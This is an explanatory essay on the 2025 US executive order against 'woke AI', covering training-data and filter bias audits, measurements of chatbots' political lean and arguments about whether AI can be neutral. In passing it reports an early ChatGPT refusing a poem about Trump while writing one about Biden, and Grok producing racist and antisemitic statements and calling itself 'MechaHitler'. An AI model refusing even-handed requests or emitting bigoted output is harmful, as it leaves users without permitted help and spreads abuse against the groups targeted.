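# AI ethics scholars and civil-rights critics on "woke AI" and whether AI can be neutral

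## What the 2025 order on "woke AI" says and who objects to it

"Woke AI" is a label, most common among American conservatives, for chatbots and image generators whose output leans left, especially on race and gender. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" (the 2025 order). The order allows federal agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) that meet two requirements, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. An LLM is a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text; ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on LLMs. AI ethics scholars, civil-rights organisations and civil-liberties organisations objected to the order for different reasons.

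Much of the dispute was already visible in a small change that OpenAI made to its image generator, DALL·E 2, in 2022. Image generators learn from pictures gathered from the web, and if most of the doctors in those pictures are men, a request for a doctor will mostly produce men. OpenAI announced a technique, presented as a way to reduce bias, to make its images "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". In the company's own tests, users were 12 times more likely after the change to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement didn't explain how the technique worked, so users tried to find out. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (New Scientist, 2022) reported that a spokesperson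 then confirmed that when a prompt described a generic person, the system added a race and a gender, with weights based on the world's population.

OpenAI said the few added words reduced a bias. A user on the company's forum, in a thread headed *DALLE*, called them a way to "artificially create diversity" without the user's consent, and three years later the 2025 order condemned "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Both descriptions fit. The two sides judge the images against different standards: the pictures on the web, the people who hold a job, or humanity as a whole. Women make up half of humanity but not half of the world's firefighters, so OpenAI's weighting was as much a choice about what pictures ought to show as a correction towards fact.

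### How a model gets its behaviour

LLM developers can make that sort of choice at several points. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in text taken largely from the web. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives the example of completing "instead of turning left, she turned ___". A model trained on billions of such sentences picks up grammar, facts, some ability to reason, and some of the biases they contain.

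In post-training, human reviewers rate possible answers under guidelines that the company writes, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rate highly. Developers also write principles for the finished model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one such document, which has a few hard rules that nobody may override and a larger set of defaults that users can change. OpenAI concedes there that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on value-laden decisions, which making the model more intelligent would not settle.

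The last stage is the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. It is placed before the conversation, and users usually can't see it. The words OpenAI added to DALL·E requests also belong at this end of the process, because they altered the request without changing the underlying model.

A political lean can enter at any of these points, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Brookings' *The politics of AI* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in a podcast that he was "most nervous about" the bias of the human raters. Where the lean enters matters for the 2025 order because its central prohibition covers only what developers encode intentionally.

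### Three senses of "bias"

People in this dispute use one word for three things.

Statistical bias is a systematic gap between a model's output and a reference distribution, often the data it learned from. OpenAI used the word this way in another post on DALL·E 2, after its engineers found that filtering the training data had created or amplified skews towards certain groups. They aimed to make the filtered model no more biased than the unfiltered one. They left biases in the original data for later, which they considered a difficult problem that was social as well as technical.

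Social bias means systematic differences in how a model describes or treats groups of people, such as women or Black people. For example, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital civil-liberties group, reports that over 90% of AI-generated images of judges showed men, while 34% of real judges are women.

Ideological bias is a systematic lean towards one side of a political dispute. Meta described this kind of bias in April 2025, when it released its Llama 4 model with a note that the leading LLMs "historically have leaned left" on debated topics. 404 Media pointed out that most research had documented a very different kind of bias, concerning race, gender and nationality.

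An image model that faithfully reproduces the pictures on the web has no statistical bias relative to its data, but it may have a great deal of social bias. If the developer corrects the social bias, the output departs from the data, and somebody will call the departure ideological. The same applies to bias mitigation in general, meaning any change a developer makes to data, training, instructions or filters to reduce social bias. Changes in the other political direction are also called ideological. Meta described its work on Llama 4 as removing bias, but Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Axios (*Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows*, 2025) that it was "a pretty blatant ideological play" for the Trump administration's favour. The LGBTQ+ organisation GLAAD said it had already seen Llama 4 refer to discredited conversion therapy in some answers.

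### From a poem about Trump to an executive order

The complaint spread in early 2023, after an article in the conservative magazine National Review. Users began posting their experiments with ChatGPT, and *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) collected some of them. ChatGPT refused to write a poem on Trump's "positive attributes", on the ground that it did not produce partisan content, but then wrote an admiring one about Joe Biden. It also would not use a racial slur even to avert a hypothetical nuclear apocalypse. The Brookings researchers reproduced a version of the poem result in mid-April 2023, but when they tried again in early May, ChatGPT wrote about Trump too.

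By July 2023 a writer in The American Mind (2023), a conservative journal, wanted to drop the word "woke" as "too subjective to be illuminating", but noted that people who used it shared the belief that the outputs skewed left. Many of them also believed the companies had done this on purpose. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The College Fix that OpenAI had "deliberately retrained" a more neutral ChatGPT to follow left-wing ideology. OpenAI replied to such complaints in February 2023 by publishing part of its reviewer guidelines, which barred reviewers from favouring any political group, and said any biases that emerged anyway were "bugs, not features".

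There was better evidence that chatbots leaned left than that anyone had intended them to. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, German researchers had found that it had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation". But NPR's report *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025), carried by Michigan Public, cited AI scholars who saw no proof that anyone had designed a major chatbot to give liberal answers and censor conservative ones. Google's Gemini image generator strengthened the charge of deliberate bias in February 2024, when it drew Black and Asian Founding Fathers. Google had in fact tuned it for diversity, and apologised for the result as an overcorrection. In December 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a Trump adviser, said that it was "100% intentional".

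Trump's first AI order, in January 2025, called for systems "free from ideological bias", according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14319*. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reports that in March the Republican congressman Jim Jordan subpoenaed 16 technology companies over suspected government pressure to censor AI products. Two White House advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, produced the July order, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Sacks credited the activist Chris Rufo, known for campaigns against diversity programmes, with helping to define "woke". Asked about ideologies, Sacks said that "really DEI is the main one".

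### What the order requires

DEI stands for "diversity, equity, and inclusion". In the official text, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an opening section on purpose lists what DEI includes when it comes to AI:

- suppressing or distorting factual information about race or sex;
- manipulating racial or sexual representation in outputs;
- incorporating concepts "like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism";
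- discriminating on the basis of race or sex.

The list oddly groups discrimination, which civil-rights law forbids, with unconscious bias and systemic racism, concepts that many researchers use to explain discrimination.

The order then gives three examples without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and Vikings. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people while doing so for other races. A third produced a response saying that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first two examples concern images, but the binding part of the order applies to LLMs, which it defines by their ability to generate natural-language responses. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) was to give agencies factors for deciding whether to apply the same rules to other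 kinds of AI.

The order's binding part sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires LLMs to give truthful answers to factual questions, to put objectivity, scientific inquiry and accuracy about history first, and to make clear when the reliable evidence is patchy or conflicting. The second, ideological neutrality, requires LLMs to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into the outputs unless the user's prompt calls for such judgments or the judgments are "readily accessible" to the user.

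A company that instructs its model to speak well of affirmative action breaks the rule unless it makes the instruction readily accessible to users or the user asked for the case in favour. The order also directs OMB to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents, and to avoid demanding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) where practicable. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) therefore classes the system prompt as an optional means of disclosure under this scheme.

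Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda", only an undisclosed one (*Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, The Star, 2025). He is right about the sentence on developers. He is less clearly right about the sentence before it, which requires neutral tools, or about the truth-seeking requirement, because neither makes an exception for disclosure. A strict official could cite either one against a tool with a disclosed agenda.

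Several critics have described the order as harsher than it is. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation (CBCF), in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), wrote that it "prohibits AI models" that incorporate or promote the listed concepts. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (2026) likewise presents the order's description of DEI as the purchasing ban itself, and *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) puts "politically neutral" in quotation marks, though the phrase does not appear in the order. The order does not require private companies to change models they do not sell to the government, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate AI in the private market. Still, the misreading is understandable, because the neutrality principle names DEI as its only example of a dogma, and the order describes DEI only through that list of concepts.

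Each new federal contract for an LLM must require the vendor to comply with the order. If the vendor fails to comply, does not fix the problem within a reasonable period, and has its contract terminated for that reason, it pays the decommissioning costs. Agencies are to amend existing contracts where practicable, and OMB may make exceptions for national security systems. OMB issued its guidance in December 2025, and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, issued contract rules in October 2026.

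### The administration's case

The administration defends the order as quality control. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) argues that Americans will increasingly learn and find information through AI, and that ideology built into a model distorts its answers, undermines historical and scientific accuracy and erodes public trust. It concludes that the government should buy tools that put truth first. At the signing, Trump promised to deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality" and said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in their models.

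EFF accepts that the First Amendment lets the government choose to buy only services that reflect its own viewpoints, but it objects to the government using that purchasing power to shape what everyone else can get. In *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means*, Oremus (2025) reported that Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI, a nonpartisan think tank, disliked the order's styling but found "the actual text is pretty reasonable". Arnold saw enforcement as the big question.

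### Three groups of critics

AI ethics scholars hold that no model is neutral, so a rule requiring neutrality demands something that does not exist. The 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots" is the usual reference for how training data favours dominant views. Rumman Chowdhury, who once led machine-learning ethics at Twitter, told Oremus that political neutrality for an AI model is "not a thing".

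Civil-rights organisations argue that anti-discrimination law should be the standard for government AI. "There's no such thing as woke AI," said Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology. She distinguished instead between AI that discriminates and AI that "actually works for all people".

Civil-liberties organisations argue that the state should not define neutrality. The Center for Democracy and Technology called the requirement "an impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ends. The center's vice president of policy, Samir Jain, added that the order is itself one-sided because it names left-leaning ideas but no right-leaning ones.

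These groups often quote one another, and EFF makes civil-rights and civil-liberties arguments on the same page. The two kinds of argument can still conflict. A government that requires its vendors to test for discriminatory output is also using contracts to shape what models produce. Civil-rights advocates can answer that the law already forbids discrimination in hiring or benefits but not holding a viewpoint, though this distinction is harder to apply when the model's product is speech. EFF also argues that socially biased models are "just worse models" because they make more mistakes. That argument relies on accuracy, which is the administration's own standard, and it is in tension with any claim that there is no neutral standpoint from which to judge.

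Jake Denton of the conservative Heritage Foundation also said in 2023 that no AI software can be politically neutral. He complained that OpenAI had "overcorrected" to the left.

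## How training data comes to favour dominant views

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), makes the best-known case that LLMs learn dominant views. They argued that the web text used to train LLMs over-represents the hegemonic view, meaning the outlook of socially dominant groups, which passes for the normal one. They called an LLM a stochastic parrot because it strings words together by probability, with no meaning behind them. Gebru and her co-author Margaret Mitchell led an ethics team at Google. According to Sánchez García and Gasser's article *Stochastic Parrots* in the magazine Science for the People, Google fired Gebru after she refused to take her name off the paper, and fired Mitchell two months later.

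### From the internet to the training set

Bender and colleagues argued that even a crawl of billions of web pages is not a sample of everybody, because it leaves people out at four points.

Training data first favours people who get online and take part. Internet users are younger than the world's population as a whole and more likely to live in rich countries, and some sites influence the data far more than others. OpenAI built the training data for GPT-2, its 2019 model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67% of US Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Wikipedia is also a common source of training data, and women and girls made up 8.8% to 15% of its editors.

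Training data also depends on who stays on the big sites. Bender and colleagues cite an ethnographic study of Twitter that documented several cases in which the platform suspended people who had received death threats and left up the accounts that had sent them. People who give up on the big sites may set up their own, but crawlers find pages by following links, so they are likely to miss sites that few others link to, such as the blogs where some older adults discuss age discrimination.

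Finally, developers filter the pages the crawler collects. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier (a program that sorts documents) to keep pages resembling Wikipedia, books and the pages Reddit users had linked to. The makers of C4, a large public training dataset, removed every page containing any of about 400 "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". Most of the words concern sex, but the list includes "twink", a slang word for a young gay man, so the filter can remove a gay community forum as well as pornography.

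Bender and colleagues also described a problem they called value-lock. Social movements change how people talk. As Black Lives Matter grew, for instance, Wikipedia editors covered police shootings of Black people faster and went back to write up older cases. A model trained before such a change keeps the older norms, and the products built on it keep repeating them. They thought full retraining was too expensive for even large companies to do often enough. Further training on newer text might help, but someone would have to choose it carefully.

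They proposed that developers choose what goes into a dataset instead of collecting everything and removing the worst afterwards. They wanted developers to seek out communities with little presence online, budget for documentation from the start, and collect only as much text as they could document.

### What Reddit users think

Bender and colleagues concluded from this chain that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training data than in the general population. The participation figures can't support this conclusion, because we can infer little about Reddit users' opinions from the fact that most of them are young men. The survey behind those figures also included questions about politics.

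That survey comes from the Pew Research Center report *Nearly Eight-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site* (Barthel, Stocking and colleagues, 2016). It found that 43% of Reddit users called themselves liberal and 19% conservative, compared with 24% and 35% of US adults. Bender and colleagues used the survey's age and gender figures but left out the political ones. Pew's sample included only 288 Reddit users, but a gap this large is still hard to attribute to chance.

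GPT-2 was trained on the pages that Reddit users linked to, not on their comments. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examined an open copy of that dataset and found that the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times supplied the most pages, and that 1% of the sites supplied 75% of the documents. The news pages reflect a dominant outlook in the sense that a fairly narrow group of professional journalists writes them, but that outlook is hardly white supremacist.

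The point about geography has better support. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that servers in the United States host 51% of the pages in C4. India, which has one of the largest English-speaking populations in the world, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States. A server's location is only a rough guide to where the writer lives, but the difference is very large.

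### What the filters remove

Within weeks of the Stochastic Parrots paper's appearance, Dodge and colleagues published the first count of what the filters removed, by comparing versions of the C4 dataset with and without the blocklist. The list had removed about 30 million documents. In a sample of 100,000 of them, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual; others concerned medicine, science, law or politics.

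The researchers then used a program to guess each document's dialect. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents the program labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned other identities. When the researchers read a sample of the removed pages by hand, they found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive, so most were the kind of page the list was meant to catch.

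Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. The filter gave higher scores to papers from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated places. Each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values raised a paper's average score by about one percentage point, as did a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. All the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools. The filter also scored articles from unreliable news outlets as highly as articles from reliable ones.

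Before the researchers adjusted for other factors, papers from Democratic-leaning counties also scored higher. In the United States, a filter that favours educated and well-off people may therefore also favour liberals. A group can be dominant in class and schooling without being conservative, though people often argue publicly as if the two were the same.

Developers have since moved from word lists towards classifiers. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes a prominent dataset called FineWeb-Edu. Its makers had Llama 3 rate web pages, then trained a classifier on those ratings to pick out "educational" text. Llama 3's ratings therefore shape which pages are used to train later models on this dataset.

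*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), the broadest recent audit, examined 12 training datasets and 16 filters. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with white Americans. African American English made up 0.18% of documents in the least filtered dataset and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that quality filters also left most toxic content in place.

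Deas and colleagues also found evidence that the dialect figures, including their own, may be unreliable. They had three native speakers check texts from C4 that the dialect program had labelled African American English. Even among texts labelled with at least 90% confidence, the speakers found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Dodge and colleagues had used the same program, so their 42% figure partly reflects the removal of pages like these.

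Most of the shortage of African American English in C4 existed before the blocklist was applied. By the same program's count, the dialect made up 0.11% of the dataset before the blocklist and 0.07% after it, so the earlier steps seem to explain more of the shortage than the filters do. A bigger crawl might not close the gap. Where the speakers found features of the dialect, they thought 51% of the texts were probably not by native speakers, and some came from companies imitating the dialect in their marketing. This is good evidence for choosing sources deliberately, as Bender and colleagues proposed.

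### How far current chatbots lean left

Chatbots produce arguments for higher taxes on the rich, which may seem odd if web text carries the views of the powerful. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a mid-2026 test in which the Washington Post put about 30 political questions to each of six models and sorted the answers by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 70%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, Grok 4.3 (from Elon Musk's company xAI) in 40%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. The sixth model was Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as "built with Christian values and conservative principles". Half of its answers gave only left-leaning arguments, twelve times as many as gave only right-leaning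 ones.

The size of the lean depends heavily on how the Post asked. Its instructions limited the models to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level and called the answer an "essay". *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes rerunning the test on two of the models, removing these conditions one at a time. The last step also dropped fringe questions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. It kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats take the left-leaning side and at least 30% of Republicans take the right-leaning side.

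| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Rerun without any of the instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Rerun without instructions or fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

Under a stricter standard, by which an answer could present both sides and still count as favouring one, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 30% of Claude's still leaned at least slightly left. The exact figures deserve some caution because the scoring was done by AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also made the two models being tested, although the author checked samples by hand.

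The word limit can't be the whole explanation either, because Gemini worked under the same limit and presented both sides 93% of the time. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* reports that in Anthropic's own test of slightly older models, Gemini, Grok and Claude all scored between 94% and 97% for even-handedness, while GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 only 66%. The two tests used products of roughly the same generation but produced quite different results for Grok. The safest reading is that most current chatbots lean mildly left, that the lean varies a good deal in strength between companies, and that forcing a short answer exaggerates it.

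### Pretraining or post-training

The White House objects to ideology that developers build in, which suggests post-training or the system prompt as the source, while the data argument concerns pretraining. The most direct evidence comes from *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), a study of three model families with publicly available training data. The researchers classified samples of documents from six datasets as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of documents in pretraining data and 2.5% in post-training data were political. Among these, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in pretraining data and by 4.5 and 6.3 to one in the two post-training datasets.

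They then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements from European voting-advice tools, collecting 2,160 answers to each statement by varying the wording and repeating the questions. Across eight policy areas, such as migration, welfare and the environment, the models' positions closely matched those in their training data, with an average correlation of 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match). OLMo 3, the only one of the three with public data for every stage, already leaned the same way after pretraining. Its post-training data leaned more strongly than its pretraining data on several issues, including welfare, but in the same direction.

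The lean seems to begin in the web text, and post-training can sharpen it. But the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pretraining datasets agreed with one another at 0.96, so a model would probably have matched data it had never seen almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say they have not shown cause and effect. On law and order, however, the data had the weakest overall slant and the models had the weakest opinions, which favours a causal link.

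Developers could still steer a model deliberately at a later stage. Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights in the Post's test, in line with Musk's public views, and The Decoder infers that somebody intervened on that topic. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, also describes experiments in which a small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral to users. But Arya shows that a conservative label, and presumably some conservative instructions, can fail to outweigh what a model has already learned. If much of the lean comes from pretraining, a chatbot can lean left without anybody having intended it, and the 2025 order's rule for developers depends on intent.

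Post-training can also produce a political lean by accident. The LessWrong post suggests several ways this could happen, and cites a 2024 experiment on reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during post-training. Researchers trained these models only to prefer truthful statements, but the models still leaned modestly left. The post's author also suspects that training a model to avoid racist abuse makes it wary of ordinary conservative opinions, because the two often appear on the same web pages. This is plausible, but the author offers no test of it.

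### What is left of the data argument

Defenders of the argument can reply that a model with a left-wing bias can also have social biases. Its answers could favour a higher minimum wage and still associate Arabs with bad driving. Dodge and colleagues tested for a similar association in UnifiedQA, a question-answering model whose pretraining included C4. They used 294,000 questions that each required a choice between people of two ethnicities. In one, an Arab woman and a Jewish woman attend classes together, and the model has to pick the bad driver. It tended to choose "Jewish" for flattering answers and "Arab" for unflattering ones. In C4, 73% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 66% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in C4's New York Times articles and absent from its Al Jazeera articles, so the choice of sources affects how the training data portrays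 each group.

UnifiedQA is several generations old, which limits what it can show about the chatbots in the Post's test. Deas and colleagues point to two studies from 2024 that found that later LLMs stereotype speakers of African American English. Grok is a more recent but cruder example. In the Post's test it gave more purely left-leaning answers than purely right-leaning ones, yet it has also produced racist and antisemitic statements, which The Decoder attributes to neglected safety rules and to users who encouraged it. The reply is therefore sound in principle and has some support, but a left lean on policy is no evidence of stereotyping either, so political lean and stereotyping need separate tests.

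The left lean counts against part of the original argument. Bender and colleagues expected web-trained models to amplify white supremacist and misogynistic views, and in 2021 they cited experiments in which models like GPT-3 produced highly toxic sentences from harmless prompts. A chatbot that argues against the death penalty and for single-payer healthcare is not simply reproducing that part of the web. AI companies now work hard to train out open bigotry because it can quickly damage them. The claim about class, place and dialect holds up better. The people who write most of the text that developers value are educated, urban and well off, and they write in standard English. In the United States such people now lean Democratic, so the same skew in the data could produce both the mild left lean and the poor coverage of African American English.

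Bender and colleagues' worry about value-lock, that models would preserve "older, less-inclusive understandings", has also been only partly borne out. Companies replace their models far more often than they thought affordable, and the LessWrong post's author judges GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 much more even-handed than their 2024 predecessors. But a model can also lag behind a change on the right. The author notes that a chatbot that defends birthright citizenship or opposes annexing Greenland is repeating what most conservatives believed until very recently. The mechanism Bender and colleagues described would preserve older understandings of any kind, including some that now count as left-wing.

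Few developers have taken up the remedy. C4 has 365 million documents, while FineWeb, the 2024 collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes, has 48.6 billion, far more than anyone could document by hand. Researchers could do these audits only because the datasets, or open copies of them, were public. Deas and colleagues point out that the training data of GPT-4o and Llama 3 are not public. For some of the most widely used models, therefore, nobody outside the companies can check whether the data came to favour dominant views at any stage.

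## Whether a language model can be politically neutral

Developers could try to train away the left lean that most chatbots show. Many AI ethics scholars expect them to fail because they think there is no neutral position for a model to reach. The strength of their argument depends on what "neutral" means, which political philosophers were debating long before chatbots existed.

### Intent, procedure and effect

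The American philosopher John Rawls asked whether a state could stay neutral between its citizens' different views of right and wrong, and he distinguished three meanings of neutrality. A state is neutral in intent if it does nothing "intended to favor or promote" one view over another. It is neutral in procedure if it decides by rules that don't depend on one side's values, for instance by giving every side the same hearing. It is neutral in effect if nothing it does makes one view more popular than another. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) quote the first definition in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* and apply it to AI developers as well as states.

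Rawls gave up on neutrality of effect. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025), he thought it futile to resist the influence that schools and similar institutions have on a society's outlook. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz likewise thought any serious political morality would help some ideals and hurt others, but he also wrote in 1986 that neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

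Suppose a chatbot writes profiles of a famous senator and an unknown challenger. The developer has no favourite, and both profiles have the same length and tone, so the chatbot is neutral in intent and in procedure. It still isn't neutral in effect, because the challenger benefits more from the publicity. If the developer drops the profiles, the senator benefits instead.

### The argument, premise by premise

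The case for impossibility runs roughly as follows:

1. Building a model requires choices about data, ratings and wording.
2. Some of those choices turn on values that people dispute.
3. Every option, including doing nothing, favours somebody.
4. So no model is neutral.

Both sides accept that building a language model involves choices. *How to Prevent Woke AI*, a series of posts by an opponent of "woke AI", describes many points at which builders can try to shape a model's output. In *AI Could Never Be 'Woke'*, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2025) counts leaving the data alone as a choice too. He argues that a model repeats the most common patterns in its data unless people intervene, and that people who intervene have to decide what to emphasise or remove. A commentary from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, goes further and calls unbiased AI practically impossible because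 the technology is designed to find patterns and sort by them. But finding patterns and sorting by them isn't enough to make a system politically biased, since a program that sorts X-rays does both without taking a side in politics.

In "Stochastic Parrots", Bender and colleagues give a good example for the second premise when they consider what it would take to detect sexually inappropriate messages. Men and women differ markedly in what they count as sexual harassment online, and the #MeToo movement has changed what many people find acceptable. Any definition a developer writes into the software will match some people's views and conflict with others'. Bender and colleagues therefore call writing one "necessarily political", even if the developer keeps the old standard. The paper appeared four years before the 2025 order.

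The example is convincing, but "political" here covers any dispute about how people should treat one another. The order is about partisan and ideological judgments, and people can disagree about a harassment filter that helps neither party. Other choices are also political in this narrower sense. A company writing guidelines for its raters, for example, may have to decide whether "illegal alien" is a legal term or an insult.

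The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Fisher and colleagues defend it by arguing that an answer halfway between left and right is itself a political position, that staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger, and that even the wish to be neutral expresses values, such as tolerance and civility, that not everybody shares. These are good points about effects, but they are less persuasive about intent and procedure. A chatbot that declines to recommend any candidate leaves the race about where it would have been without the chatbot, and it is a stretch to call this a favour to the front-runner. Fisher and colleagues allow that some narrower forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept that these forms rest on values like tolerance.

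They also argue that nobody can verify neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and nobody can know what a developer intended. But neutrality could exist even if it is hard to verify, and courts regularly infer intent from evidence. They make a more modest technical argument that, because models generate text partly at random, even a model that was balanced on average would sometimes produce a slanted answer.

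The argument therefore counts against neutrality of effect, but leaves open whether a developer can avoid deliberately favouring a side. Salvaggio calls the order's ban on intentionally encoding ideology an impossible demand and cites Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI instructed it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. But xAI could have left that instruction out. Salvaggio's better point is that Grok would still have had whatever lean its training data gave it. Nobody would have encoded that lean intentionally, however, so it would not have broken the ban.

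### A hundred chief executives

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a user asks an image generator for 100 pictures of "a chief executive". Men make up 90% of the chief executives in the training pictures and 75% of those in the workforce. The developer could follow any of three rules.

| Rule | Men in the 100 images | What the developer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Match the training data | 90 | The people who took and posted the pictures are a good guide |
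| Match the workforce | 75 | Pictures should show who holds the job now |
| Split evenly | 50 | Pictures should show who could hold the job |

The workforce rule would require the developer to choose between American companies and companies worldwide, and between large firms and all firms. The order's truth-seeking principle would seem to favour this rule because it looks the most factual, but the user didn't ask a factual question. Matching the training data takes the least work, so it is easy to mistake for having no rule.

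Facts determine more of what a picture should show when the request is specific. The men who signed the Declaration of Independence were white, and a picture that shows otherwise is wrong by any standard. Salvaggio himself blames poor testing for Gemini's racially diverse historical figures. The lack of a neutral rule for depicting chief executives doesn't excuse such errors.

### Neutrality by degrees

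Fisher and colleagues accept the argument that neutrality is impossible but still want developers to aim for it, because neutrality respects people's right to make up their own minds and because reasonable people disagree about politics. Following Raz, they look for approximations, and they describe eight. Some apply to a single answer, some to a whole system, and one to all the systems on the market.

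| Level | Approximation | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The model doesn't answer | Users may miss information they need, such as what their rights are |
| Answer | Avoidance | The model offers related facts but no direct answer | It can frustrate users, and the choice of fact can suggest a position |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out all reasonable views | Somebody must decide what is reasonable, and weak claims may look as good as strong ones |
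| Answer | Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels it | The label doesn't remove the slant |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | It can't tailor its answers |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The model matches each user's politics | It reinforces what users already believe |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | Users who know about a bias can still be swayed by it |
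| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Many models with different leanings compete | Users face contradictory answers, and most current models lean the same way |

Each approximation has a formal definition. Uniform neutrality, for example, is M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), which means that the model M should answer a question x in about the same way given either of two sets of background facts, K and L, about the user or the topic. A voter who asks where to register should get an equally useful answer in a liberal state and a conservative one, and the model should answer a question about Trump as warmly as one about Obama. Reflective neutrality requires nearly the opposite, since it gives each user a model that shares that user's bias, so one chatbot could hardly satisfy both definitions.

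A market meets the definition of neutrality through diversity when the variance in its models' answers to a question exceeds some threshold. Variance measures how far apart the answers are but not where they are centred, so a market whose models ranged from the centre to the far left could qualify as neutral.

Dai and Xiao think developers should keep several conflicting measures of neutrality, because each reflects some group's idea of it. They compare this to fairness in prediction, where three common definitions can all hold at once only in special cases. In a study they cite, Bell and colleagues examined 18 real datasets and found that many models came close to satisfying conflicting definitions when small gaps between groups were allowed. This gives some support to Raz's idea that neutrality is a matter of degree, but measures of political neutrality may be harder to reconcile.

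Fisher and colleagues also tested how often existing models used the four answer-level approximations. They reported results for ten models from 2024 and early 2025, although Dai and Xiao describe the test as covering nine models and 7,314 queries. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99% of its answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 98%, Llama 3.3 in 92% and DeepSeek's R1 in 69%. R1 took a side without labelling it in 21% of its answers. Small differences between models mean little because GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, human checks of a small sample produced 75% agreement, and the percentages suggest about one scored answer per question.

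The researchers also turned articles of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into opinion questions and decided that a model should answer these directly, without balancing one view against another. GPT-4o did so 65% of the time and Claude only 8%. Claude mostly presented several views, which would have counted as a success on the political questions. So the researchers had to decide which questions were still open before they could measure neutrality. Many Americans would consider the Declaration's right to housing and medical care an open question.

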